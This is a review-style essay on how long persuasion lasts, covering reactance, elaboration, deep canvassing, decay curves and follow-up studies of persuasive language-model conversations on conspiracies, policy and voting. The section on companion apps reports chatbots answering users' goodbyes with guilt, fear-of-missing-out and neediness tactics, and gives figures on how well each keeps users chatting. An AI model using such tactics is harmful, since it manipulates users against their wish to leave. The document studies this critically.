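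Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies, with almost 5,000 participants, compared different accounts of what reactance consists of. The account that best fit the data treated it as a mixture of anger and arguing back, so closely linked that they act as one reaction. A message that provokes this reaction doesn't necessarily backfire, because arguing back may only cancel out the message's effect and leave the person's opinion unchanged.

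Bessarabova (2010) found that when a message strongly threatened people's freedom, their attitudes and intentions moved away from what it recommended. The experiment varied the delay before people answered, up to two minutes. This reactance may therefore be visible before a conversation ends, and an end-of-dialogue reward could penalise the agent for provoking it if the user says what they think. But the reward would miss a user who says yes to escape the pressure and then does the opposite.

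Some of the longest follow-up evidence on pressure in conversation comes from counselling for problem drinkers. William Miller, Gayle Benefield and Scott Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 drinkers to a confrontational counselling style, a more sympathetic, client-centred style, or a six-week wait. Clients in the confrontational group argued, interrupted and otherwise resisted significantly more. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that the style caused the resistance.

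The finding about drinking is weaker. Across both styles, the more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later, with a correlation of .65. But the researchers hadn't assigned clients to different amounts of confrontation. Counsellors may have confronted the clients who drank most or seemed least willing to change, and those clients might have done badly with any counsellor.

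The researchers found no significant difference in drinking between the randomly assigned counselling styles, though with so few clients they could have missed a real one. Clients who received counselling straight away cut down more than those who had to wait. The study gives a reason to suspect that confrontation does harm, but it doesn't show that confrontational counselling was worse than no counselling.

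### What companion apps say when users leave

Pressure from chatbots is easiest to observe when a user says they want to leave and the program replies with a reason to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this on six apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and coded them for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

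Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none, so a companion app doesn't have to produce them. Not every user would see a manipulative reply, because many leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

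They then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, participants chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The bot sent either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, different participants read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

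| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 0.93 | 70 |

All five replies increased engagement, and the one that used fear of missing out worked best. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14 times, a figure that is high partly because hardly anyone wrote back after a neutral goodbye. People sent three or four more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer. The effect was much the same when they had chatted for only five minutes beforehand.

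The promise of one more thing made people curious, while the other replies seem to have kept them typing partly through anger, which led to more messages but not more time in the chat. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply and found that 75% of participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, but others wrote things like "weirdo..." or "Are you threatening me?", which a simple message count would also record as engagement. Reactance can therefore raise a short-term score even though it might make someone delete the app.

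The guilt-inducing replies didn't seem to work by making participants feel guilty. Participants' ratings of how guilty they felt explained none of the extra engagement, perhaps because they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year might respond differently.

De Freitas warns developers in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that some of these tactics may drive users away. The evidence comes from people who read a single exchange from an app they had never used and said whether they would leave. Nobody recorded whether users of a real app left. The stated intention to leave rose significantly for only three of the five tactics, and fear of missing out, the most effective at keeping people in the chat, wasn't one of them. A developer could take these results as a reason to use subtler manipulation.

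Readers in the last experiment rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one. It may therefore be too simple to say, as De Freitas does in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), that people aren't very good at detecting this tactic. Readers apparently noticed that something was off about the promise of one more thing, but didn't consider it a reason to leave. Noticing may still offer some protection, since De Freitas (2026) reports in a webinar on *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that people are less likely to stay out of curiosity when they think the reply is meant to manipulate them.

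### How common is backfire?

The backfire effect drew wide attention after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. American conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. If that were typical, any agent that contradicted its users would risk strengthening the beliefs it was trying to correct.

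Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing politically divisive ones where backfire seemed most likely, and found none that produced it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

This is strong evidence that contradicting people seldom backfires, but it is less informative about pressuring them. The corrections gave people information and let them decide for themselves, whereas the messages in reactance experiments tell people what they must do. Wood and Porter also measured beliefs about facts, and a person can accept that smoking causes cancer and still resent being told to stop.

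Nyhan has since argued that backfire doesn't explain why false political beliefs survive. In a 2021 review, he concluded that corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, but that the improvement often wears off or is undone by what politicians and the media say later.

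## What makes a change of attitude or behaviour last

The effects of persuasion usually fade, as Nyhan found with corrections. Psychologists' best-known explanation for the exceptions is that an opinion tends to last when the person has thought hard about the reasons for it.

### The elaboration likelihood model

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets out a theory that began as an attempt to explain why some attitude changes outlast others. Elaboration means how carefully a person thinks about the arguments on an issue. It ranges from no thought to weighing every argument and fitting the conclusions into what the person already believes. It depends on motivation, such as whether the issue affects the person, and on ability, such as whether they know the subject or are distracted by a television in the background.

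People who think a lot about a message and find its arguments convincing change their minds by what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. People who think little about it may change their minds by the peripheral route, relying on a cue such as a likeable speaker or an expert's title. Ben took the central route when he worked out what cigarettes cost him in a year, whereas a user who decided to quit because the chatbot sounded like a doctor would have taken the peripheral route. Right after the chat, both might rate their wish to quit at 70 out of 100.

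The model predicts that Ben's change will last longer than the other user's, affect his behaviour more and hold up better when a friend argues against it. Ben has connected the new conclusion to other things he knows, so he can work out again why he wanted to quit even if he forgets the chat, whereas the other user remembers only that the agent sounded authoritative.

Under the model, thinking harder does not always produce more agreement, because someone who examines weak arguments closely will notice that they are weak. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes*, showed students an advertisement for a razor. Argument quality mattered more to students who expected to choose a razor as a gift, while celebrity endorsers mattered more to those who expected to choose something else. People also sometimes use thinking to defend what they already believe, so a durable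 opinion is not necessarily accurate.

### Does thoughtful change last longer?

In 1992 Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty compared how long persuasion lasted in people with high and low need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. An advertisement for a new product persuaded both groups equally, but over the next two days the change in attitude faded less in the group with high need for cognition.

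Cárdaba, Briñol and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes*, ran a similar test with 76 students in Madrid. Some read a message in favour of South American immigrants. It contained seven strong arguments, along with cues such as prestigious sources that could persuade people who gave it little thought. Right afterwards, these students rated immigrants 6.07 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.03 for students who had read about swipe cards. Need for cognition made no significant difference to the size of this effect.

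Two days later, the effect of the message differed with students' need for cognition. The standardised effect was .49 among students high in need for cognition and −.17, not significantly different from zero, among those low in it. Cárdaba and colleagues adjusted both figures for the students' answers on the first day, so the figures show that the two groups diverged, but not what share of the original effect each kept.

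Two days is a short follow-up, and researchers can't randomly assign people to enjoy thinking. Students who enjoy it might also have read more about immigration during those two days. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) avoided the assignment problem by giving some students a reason to think. Students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview in which an administrator argued either for a three-term year or for sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one. The administrator also either praised or insulted undergraduates.

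About ten days later, someone phoned the students for what seemed to be an unrelated campus survey. These were the results for the likeable administrator, in points on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic:

| What students expected to discuss | Change at first | Change after about 10 days | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic of the interview | 2.48 | 2.78 | 1.12 |
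| A different topic | 2.59 | 1.65 | 0.64 |

The drop in the second row was statistically significant, unlike the rise in the first. A reward given at the end of the dialogue would have scored the two groups almost equally, with the group whose change faded scoring slightly higher.

This is good evidence that having a reason to think makes a change last, but it doesn't show when the thinking has to happen. The later session never took place, so students in the first group still expected to discuss the topic when they were phoned. Their opinions may have lasted because they had kept thinking about it for ten days, rather than because they had read the interview more carefully.

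Emotion, as well as thinking, can make attitudes durable. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, review more recent evidence that attitudes based mainly on emotion are less likely to change over time than those based mainly on reasoning. Attitudes also tend to be stronger when people connect them to their morals or identity. An attitude to smoking based on the reasons Ben worked out might therefore last less well than one based on another smoker's horror at watching a parent die of lung cancer.

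### Does a conversation make people think harder?

A chatbot seems well placed to encourage elaboration, because the user has to answer its arguments instead of just reading them. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this interaction makes it more persuasive. In two experiments with 3,681 Americans, the language model GPT-4 argued against participants' existing views on immigration or on politics in school classrooms. It argued for one side to participants with neutral views.

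Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one the model had tailored to their background and opinions. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued with them directly. A fourth had a conversation of the same length in which the model used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that encourages people to find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

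The messages and conversations generally moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither arguing with the model nor reading a tailored message was clearly more persuasive than reading the generic message. Motivational interviewing often had the weakest effect, and on immigration it had no significant effect on attitudes. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points between the methods, so they would have detected a big advantage for conversation.

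Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need revising. Their results count against the idea that a short conversation persuades people more at the time, but the study didn't measure whether attitude changes lasted. Participants answered the attitude questions before and straight after the message or conversation, in the same survey. Chaiken's two groups also looked alike straight after the message.

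The design also varied whether people had a conversation, which isn't the same as how hard they thought. Someone earning $3 for a survey can type six replies without much thought, and someone reading a single message may think about it carefully. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that elaboration might require more personal motivation than their participants had, and that repeated conversations might work better.

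### People voicing their own reasons

Self-persuasion means getting people to produce the arguments themselves. In 1965 Irving Janis and Leon Mann asked young women who smoked to act out a visit to a doctor who tells them they have lung cancer. Two weeks later, these women reported smoking about ten fewer cigarettes a day, while women who had only listened to a recording of such a session reported about five fewer. The role-players still reported a larger reduction 18 months later. The study had only 26 women, though, and the acting may have worked by frightening them rather than by getting them to produce arguments.

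Even expecting to explain something to others may help a change of attitude last. *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set* (1990) reports four studies with 508 students and other adults. Before reading a persuasive message, some of them learned that they would have to pass its contents on. Two to five months later, they had kept more of the change in attitude than those who had no such task. This follow-up was much longer than Chaiken's. The result fits hers, since the students in her study whose change of opinion lasted better also expected to talk about what they had read.

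Motivational interviewing applies a similar idea to counselling. William Miller, who also ran the trial of confrontational counselling, developed it for problem drinkers, and he and Stephen Rollnick later extended it to other problems. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects the answers back, and listens for "change talk". This is anything the client says in favour of changing, such as "I'd like to be able to run with my kids". "Sustain talk" is anything the client says in favour of carrying on as before.

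Change talk on its own is a poor predictor of change. In 2014 Molly Magill and colleagues pooled studies that had coded counselling sessions and followed clients up. Counsellors who used the recommended methods heard more change talk, but the amount of it didn't significantly predict how clients did later. More sustain talk, in which clients argue for carrying on as they are, did predict worse outcomes, and the balance between the two predicted outcomes weakly. A stop-smoking chatbot rewarded for every reason to quit that a user gave would therefore miss sustain talk, the more informative measure. These findings are correlations, however. Clients who argue for carrying on may be the ones least ready to stop, so getting them to argue less might not help.

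Motivational interviewing may also suit some topics better than others. Many smokers already have reasons to quit and need only recall them. Someone firmly opposed to immigration may have few arguments of their own in its favour, and Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 not to introduce new ones in its interviews.

### Deep canvassing

The best-known evidence that a single conversation can have a lasting effect comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners have long, non-judgmental conversations with voters on their doorsteps. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported an experiment in Miami on prejudice against transgender people. Canvassers spoke to some voters for about ten minutes, asking them to remember a time when others had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people's experiences were similar. They talked to other voters about recycling.

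The 501 voters then received follow-up surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit, which removed much of the pressure to please the canvasser. Voters who had talked about prejudice felt warmer towards transgender people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there three months later. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after seeing arguments against it.

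Later experiments found smaller effects that also lasted. Kalla and Broockman reported three in 2020. Across them, 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States about transgender people or unauthorised immigrants. In the first experiment, conversations using only arguments had no effect. Adding an exchange of personal stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, but only by 0.08 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be two points.

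Deep canvassing may work because of what voters hear rather than what they say, although it resembles self-persuasion in that voters do much of the talking. Broockman and Kalla originally explained its effects partly by the effort of thinking about another person's perspective. In 2023 they compared different ways of using stories and found the strongest evidence for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the group concerned. This finding casts doubt on how much the voter's own story contributes.

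### How fast persuasion fades

Political advertising shows how unusual a three-month effect is. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) worked with Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, which let them randomise where and when its television advertisements ran. According to figures quoted in Washington Monthly, every 1,000 gross rating points of advertising (about ten advertisements seen by the average viewer) raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points in the week they ran. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points, or practically nothing.

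*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) studied advertising in the 2000 presidential election and in state and congressional races in 2006. Most of the effect disappeared quickly, but in the presidential campaign some of it lasted at least six weeks. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) followed up with participants in 18 survey experiments, in which people read or watch something and then answer questions. On average, about half the effect remained after ten days.

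One way to describe this kind of fading is with a half-life, the time it takes for an effect to shrink by half. If E₀ is the immediate effect, h is the half-life and t is the time since the conversation, then the effect that remains is

E(t) = E₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

With a half-life of ten days, an effect of 4 points falls to 2 points after ten days, 1 after twenty and 0.5 after thirty. The formula also works in reverse. If p is the persistence ratio at time t, the half-life is

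h = t × ln 2 / ln(1/p)

In the earlier stop-smoking example, a quarter of the effect remained after eight weeks. It had halved twice, so its half-life was four weeks. The effect of Perry's advertisements faded much faster. Even if a twentieth of it had survived the week, its half-life would have been only about a day and a half.

However, the formula assumes that the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, and the presidential campaign suggests that this can be wrong. Part of an effect may fade quickly while the rest stays. For example, a message with an immediate effect of 4 points could follow either of two curves. In the first, the whole effect has a half-life of ten days. In the second, 1 point is permanent and the other 3 have a half-life of about 6.3 days.

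| Days since the message | Whole effect fades | Part of the effect is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

The curves are identical at the start and on day ten, but by day 60 one effect is about 16 times the other. A researcher who follows people up only once can't tell which curve the effect is following, so Coppock's ten-day average is a poor basis for predicting what remains after a year. That average could also partly reflect a mix of messages, some with effects that last almost completely and others with effects that vanish within days.

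### The sleeper effect

Persuasion occasionally grows instead of fading. During the Second World War, researchers tested a film about the Battle of Britain on American soldiers. The film had little effect on opinions after five days but a stronger one after nine weeks, according to Psych Web's *Persuasion and Attitude Change*. Carl Hovland and colleagues called this the sleeper effect. They suspected that soldiers had at first discounted the film as propaganda, then forgotten where the information came from.

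Suppose a user reads a chatbot's detailed case for nicotine gum, then learns that a gum manufacturer runs the chatbot. She might be unimpressed that evening but view the gum more favourably six weeks later, when she remembers the case better than its source. Her opinion improves because she no longer has a good reason for doubt in mind, so people can grow more favourable over time without having reflected on the arguments and found them sound.

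Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) distinguish a true sleeper effect from other patterns that can look like it. Suppose a control group rates the gum at 50 out of 100 throughout. If users rate it at 53 after the chat and 57 six weeks later, that is a true sleeper effect. If their rating stays at 53 while the rating among users of a more trusted chatbot falls from 62 to 56, the difference between the chatbots has narrowed, but neither group has become more persuaded. If the chat annoys users so much that their rating starts at 46 and then returns to 50, the chat's initial negative effect has only worn off.

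True sleeper effects need fairly particular conditions. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that persuasion increased over time when both the arguments and the reason for distrust initially made a strong impression. The effect depends on distrust wearing off while the arguments are remembered. The increase was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for distrust after the message rather than before it. A user who knows about the manufacturer from the start may never take in the arguments.

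### The gap between intention and behaviour

An attitude can last for years without changing what a person does. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran's (2006) meta-analysis covered 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations compared with a control group, while behaviour changed by 0.36. Changing people's intentions therefore did change their behaviour, but by much less.

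Intentions influenced behaviour less when people lacked control over the behaviour or were in situations that encourage habits. Both conditions are likely to apply to users of a stop-smoking chatbot. Ben may sincerely intend to quit and still smoke at eleven the next morning, because he has done so every working day for ten years.

Deciding in advance when, where and how to act can narrow the gap. Peter Gollwitzer calls such a plan an implementation intention, and it often takes the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Ben might decide that if he wants a cigarette at eleven, he will walk to the corner shop for a coffee. The situation should then remind him of the plan, so he doesn't have to decide again while craving a cigarette. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found that plans like this improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations.

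Large field experiments have found smaller effects. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent employees of an American company a letter about free flu vaccinations at work. The vaccination rate was 33.1% among those whose letter gave only the clinic times, and 4.2 percentage points higher when the letter also asked people to write down the date and time they planned to go. Asking for the date alone raised the rate by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

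Giving up smoking or getting fit means acting on the same intention repeatedly, whereas a vaccination takes one visit. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked members of a private gym to choose the days and times they would visit during the next two weeks. Most of the 877 people in the experiment thought planning was helpful, but those who made plans went no more often than those who didn't.

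## How long the effects of persuasive AI conversations last

Most of the follow-up studies described so far involved human persuaders, advertisements or letters. More recently, a few research teams have followed up with people weeks or months after a conversation with a persuasive language model. The persistence ratios they found range from about 0.3 to more than 1, and the highest ratios require the most caution to interpret.

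### Conspiracy beliefs

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported the first well-known result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and had the language model GPT-4 Turbo argue with each of them, using evidence tailored to that person's beliefs. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who was 80% sure of a theory would end up about 64% sure. Two months later the effect was still there, apparently at full strength, which would make the persistence ratio about 1.

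This result was surprising because, according to influential theories, conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because the evidence in them wasn't compelling or specific enough.

The 20% fall and the two-month result come from the paper as first published and now need some caution. The study's public archive, *Data from* (2024), has included correction data since September 2026, and its summary now gives the number of believers in the main analyses as 2,044.

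Later studies have found immediate effects on other beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. A five-turn conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs about the attack by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with chatting about something else or reading a fact sheet. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports that the approach also works on antisemitic theories, and *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) reports that it works on false beliefs about elections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on both of these last two studies, so neither is an independent replication.

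### Political opinions

Changes in opinions about policy seem to fade more. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants in total, the first of which included a follow-up. British adults rated a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a language model that tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, and the rest read a non-political message.

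Right after a chat with GPT-4o, people's opinions were 8.80 points closer to the model's position than the control group's. A month later the difference was 3.17 points, or 36% of the initial effect. In a second chat, which covered a much wider range of issues, the effect fell from 8.99 points to 3.75, or 42% of its initial size.

If these effects shrank by the same proportion every day, their half-life was about 20 to 24 days, roughly twice the ten-day half-life in Coppock's survey experiments. But there was only one follow-up, so the later rate of decay is unknown. After six months, the first chat's effect could be about 0.02 points if it kept shrinking at the same rate, or 3.17 points if the effect remaining at the follow-up was permanent.

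It isn't clear why the conspiracy result lasted so much better. A person who learns that a specific claim is false may seldom hear anything new in its favour, whereas someone who changes their mind about immigration will soon hear politicians and friends argue the other side. The two studies also differed in their participants, questions and models, so this is only a guess.

### Voting intentions

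To change a vote, a persuasive effect only has to last until polling day. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had language models argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with American voters before the 2024 presidential election. Afterwards, people who had heard the case for Harris were 3.06 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had heard the case for Trump. In the same comparison, the case for Trump raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 2.22 points.

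The researchers later surveyed participants again and tested whether the people whose positions had changed the most just after the chat were still the furthest from where they had started. For each point someone had initially moved on the question of voting for Harris, they were still 0.54 points from their starting position, on average. The figure for Trump was 0.67.

These numbers compare individuals with each other rather than one randomly assigned group with another, so they are not true persistence ratios. A voter who was already drifting towards Harris would count as lastingly persuaded even if the chat did not cause the shift.

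Another analysis in the supplement gets closer to a persistence ratio. It estimates how much of the difference between the two groups carried over into the later survey through people's immediate changes. It also makes the cautious assumption that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view. The remaining differences were 1.12 points for Harris and 0.96 for Trump, or about 0.37 and 0.43 of the immediate effects. (The supplement also gives a figure of 0.72 for how strongly people preferred one candidate, but the same number and margin of error appear in both analyses, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

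Lin and colleagues also ran experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The immediate effects on voting intentions were larger than in the American experiment, at about 6 to 10 points, but the supplement describes follow-up methods only for the American one. All three experiments measured how people said they would vote rather than how they voted.

### Opinions after 18 weeks

The longest follow-up is in Sheen's (2025) University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*. GPT-3.5 argued for legalising the sale of kidneys, which is much more popular with American economists than with the public. The 632 participants rated the idea from 1 to 9. Most then chatted with the model for about four minutes, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. Of the original participants, 79% answered again after one week, 71% after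 seven weeks and 55% after 18 weeks.

Chatting initially made people more favourable by 0.42 standard deviations compared with the control group. The effect was 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after 18 weeks, which gives persistence ratios of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The last two effects weren't statistically significant.

These ratios may exaggerate how much the effect faded. People's opinions shift for many reasons over four months, so the changes in their ratings vary more. That makes the effect smaller in standard deviations, even if the difference in points stays the same.

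After 18 weeks, people who had chatted were 0.32 points more favourable than at the start, and the control group was 0.04 points less favourable. The difference of 0.36 points is about 60% of the difference right after the chat. But only 85 people were left in the control group, and the margin of error runs from about −0.1 to 0.85 points, so the effect could have disappeared completely or lasted in full.

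In a second experiment with 867 participants, Sheen had GPT-4o discuss either kidney sales or free trade with some of them. It told them either why their own party supported the policy or why the opposing party opposed it. The effect fell from 0.36 standard deviations to 0.13 a week later and was no longer significant. Sheen still calls the arguments persuasive in the long term, because people who had chatted remained more favourable than at the start. However, the control group had also moved in that direction by then, so some of that change might have happened without the chatbot.

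Sheen expected conversation to make attitudes last because answering a chatbot should require more thought than reading. The second experiment gave this idea mixed support. A week later, people who remembered the chat more vividly had changed their attitudes slightly more (r = .12), but how accurately they remembered the argument made no difference. More thought could still have helped attitudes last, since people can keep a conclusion after forgetting the argument that led to it, but neither experiment measured how hard people thought during the chat.

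### Choices between products

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, came a little closer to measuring behaviour. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four animated characters, type to a text chatbot, or have no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Participants then saw four pairs of products on a screen and chose one from each pair, without buying it. The products in each pair had the same price, but one had less packaging.

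All four characters increased the number of low-packaging products people chose right after the conversation. About two months later, 287 participants returned and did a similar task before having another conversation. The effects below are differences from the group that had no conversation, in products out of four:

| Conversation with | Immediate effect | Effect after about two months | Persistence ratio |
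|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.49 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Emma Watson | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 | Not meaningful |

Only the beluga's effect was statistically significant at two months. Its ratio of 1.34 suggests that the effect grew, but participants could talk to the same character again in a session in between. A technical fault left usable records of that session for only 142 people. The later figures therefore can't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts. The immediate effects were also measured in all participants, but the later ones only in the half who came back.

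There is also no good evidence that a whale character is more persuasive in the long run than a celebrity character. The beluga's lead over the average of the other three characters at two months was 0.33 products, which narrowly missed statistical significance. With about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference or produced a lead like this by chance.

The control group had no conversation, but the average among those who returned still rose from 1.98 low-packaging products to 2.71, perhaps because they had worked out what the task was about. The beluga group's average rose by 1.22. A before-and-after comparison of the beluga group alone would therefore have made the whale look almost twice as effective as the comparison with the control group does.

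The conversations didn't significantly change how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause, or how willing they were to share climate information. Talking to the beluga character initially improved general attitudes to the environment by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Two months later, the estimate was 0.29 points and no longer significant. One participant who had talked to the beluga reported thinking about refills with every purchase, and some who had talked to other characters described similar changes. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn didn't check whether people's actual shopping had changed.

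### The follow-ups compared

The table shows the share of participants who returned where the figure is available. "SD" means standard deviations.

| Study and model | What it measured | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 20% lower | About the same | About 1, before correction |
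| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o, first chat | Opinion of a policy | 1 month | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 0.36 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o, second chat | Opinion of a policy | 1 month | 8.99 points | 3.75 points | 0.42 |
| Lin and colleagues, language models arguing for Harris or Trump | Intention to vote for Harris | Later survey | 3.06 points | 1.12 points | About 0.37 |
| Sheen, GPT-3.5 | Opinion of kidney sales | 1 week (79% returned) | 0.42 SD | 0.26 SD | 0.62 |
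| Sheen, GPT-3.5 | Opinion of kidney sales | 7 weeks (71%) | 0.42 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.33 |
| Sheen, GPT-3.5 | Opinion of kidney sales | 18 weeks (55%) | 0.42 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.31 |
| Sheen, GPT-4o | Opinion of kidney sales or free trade | 1 week (78%) | 0.36 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.36 |
| Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, beluga | Choice of products on a screen | 2 months (50%) | 0.49 products | 0.66 products | 1.34, after a possible second chat |

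About 0.4 of the effect remained for both political opinions and voting intentions. These studies share two researchers but used different questions in different countries. The rest of the table is harder to compare, because a ratio measured after one week is weak evidence of what remains after two months, and the Lin figure compares two persuasive conversations with each other rather than with no persuasion.

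The people who returned may also have differed from those who didn't. In the beluga study, they were older and more conscientious on average. People who stay in a study may also be more likely to keep to the decisions they made in it.

### Do the most persuasive methods last longest?

The best evidence on this question comes from a part of the Hackenburg experiment in which some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The researchers assigned people to the message or the conversation at random and followed up both groups:

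| Method | Immediate effect | Effect after one month | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 8.80 points | 3.17 points | 0.36 |
| Message | 6.05 points | 3.00 points | 0.50 |

The conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, but a month later its lead had shrunk from 2.75 points to 0.17. A reward based on the immediate change would strongly favour the conversation, even though the two methods ended up about equal.

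The conversation's lead over the message shrank by a statistically significant amount, but that doesn't prove that the conversation lost a larger share of its effect. If both methods had kept 36% of their effect, the lead would still have fallen to about one point. The estimate of the message's effect after a month is also imprecise, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 points. The result still counts against the idea that conversations change people's minds for longer by making them think harder.

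Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models to one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide lots of facts and evidence worked best at first, moving opinions 2.29 points more than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to use deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction. Repeating this comparison after a month would be most useful, because deep canvassing by humans has had effects that lasted for months. But the published one-month results combine all the strategies, so they don't show whether deep canvassing was still less persuasive by then.

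Sheen did report results for separate kinds of argument. The chatbot argued from the good of society (utilitarian), from moral duty (deontological), through emotion or by telling a story (narrative). These are the changes from people's starting opinions, in standard deviations, without subtracting the change in the control group:

| Argument | Right after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
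| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The thesis concludes that only narrative arguments still worked after seven weeks. Only their change was statistically significant, but barely (p = .045), and the change from utilitarian arguments was close to significant (p = .08). When Sheen compared the groups directly, their changes over seven weeks didn't differ significantly. By 18 weeks, neither the narrative nor the utilitarian change was significant on its own, and the utilitarian one was very slightly larger.

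The two arguments that did best at first also did best after 18 weeks. If that pattern is real, an immediate reward would have been a reasonably good way to choose among these four arguments. But each group had only 60 to 70 people left by then, so the order could be due to chance.

The comparison between characters in the beluga study suggests the opposite, since Greta Thunberg had the largest immediate effect and the whale had the largest later one. This is also weak evidence, because the differences between the characters weren't significant at either time.

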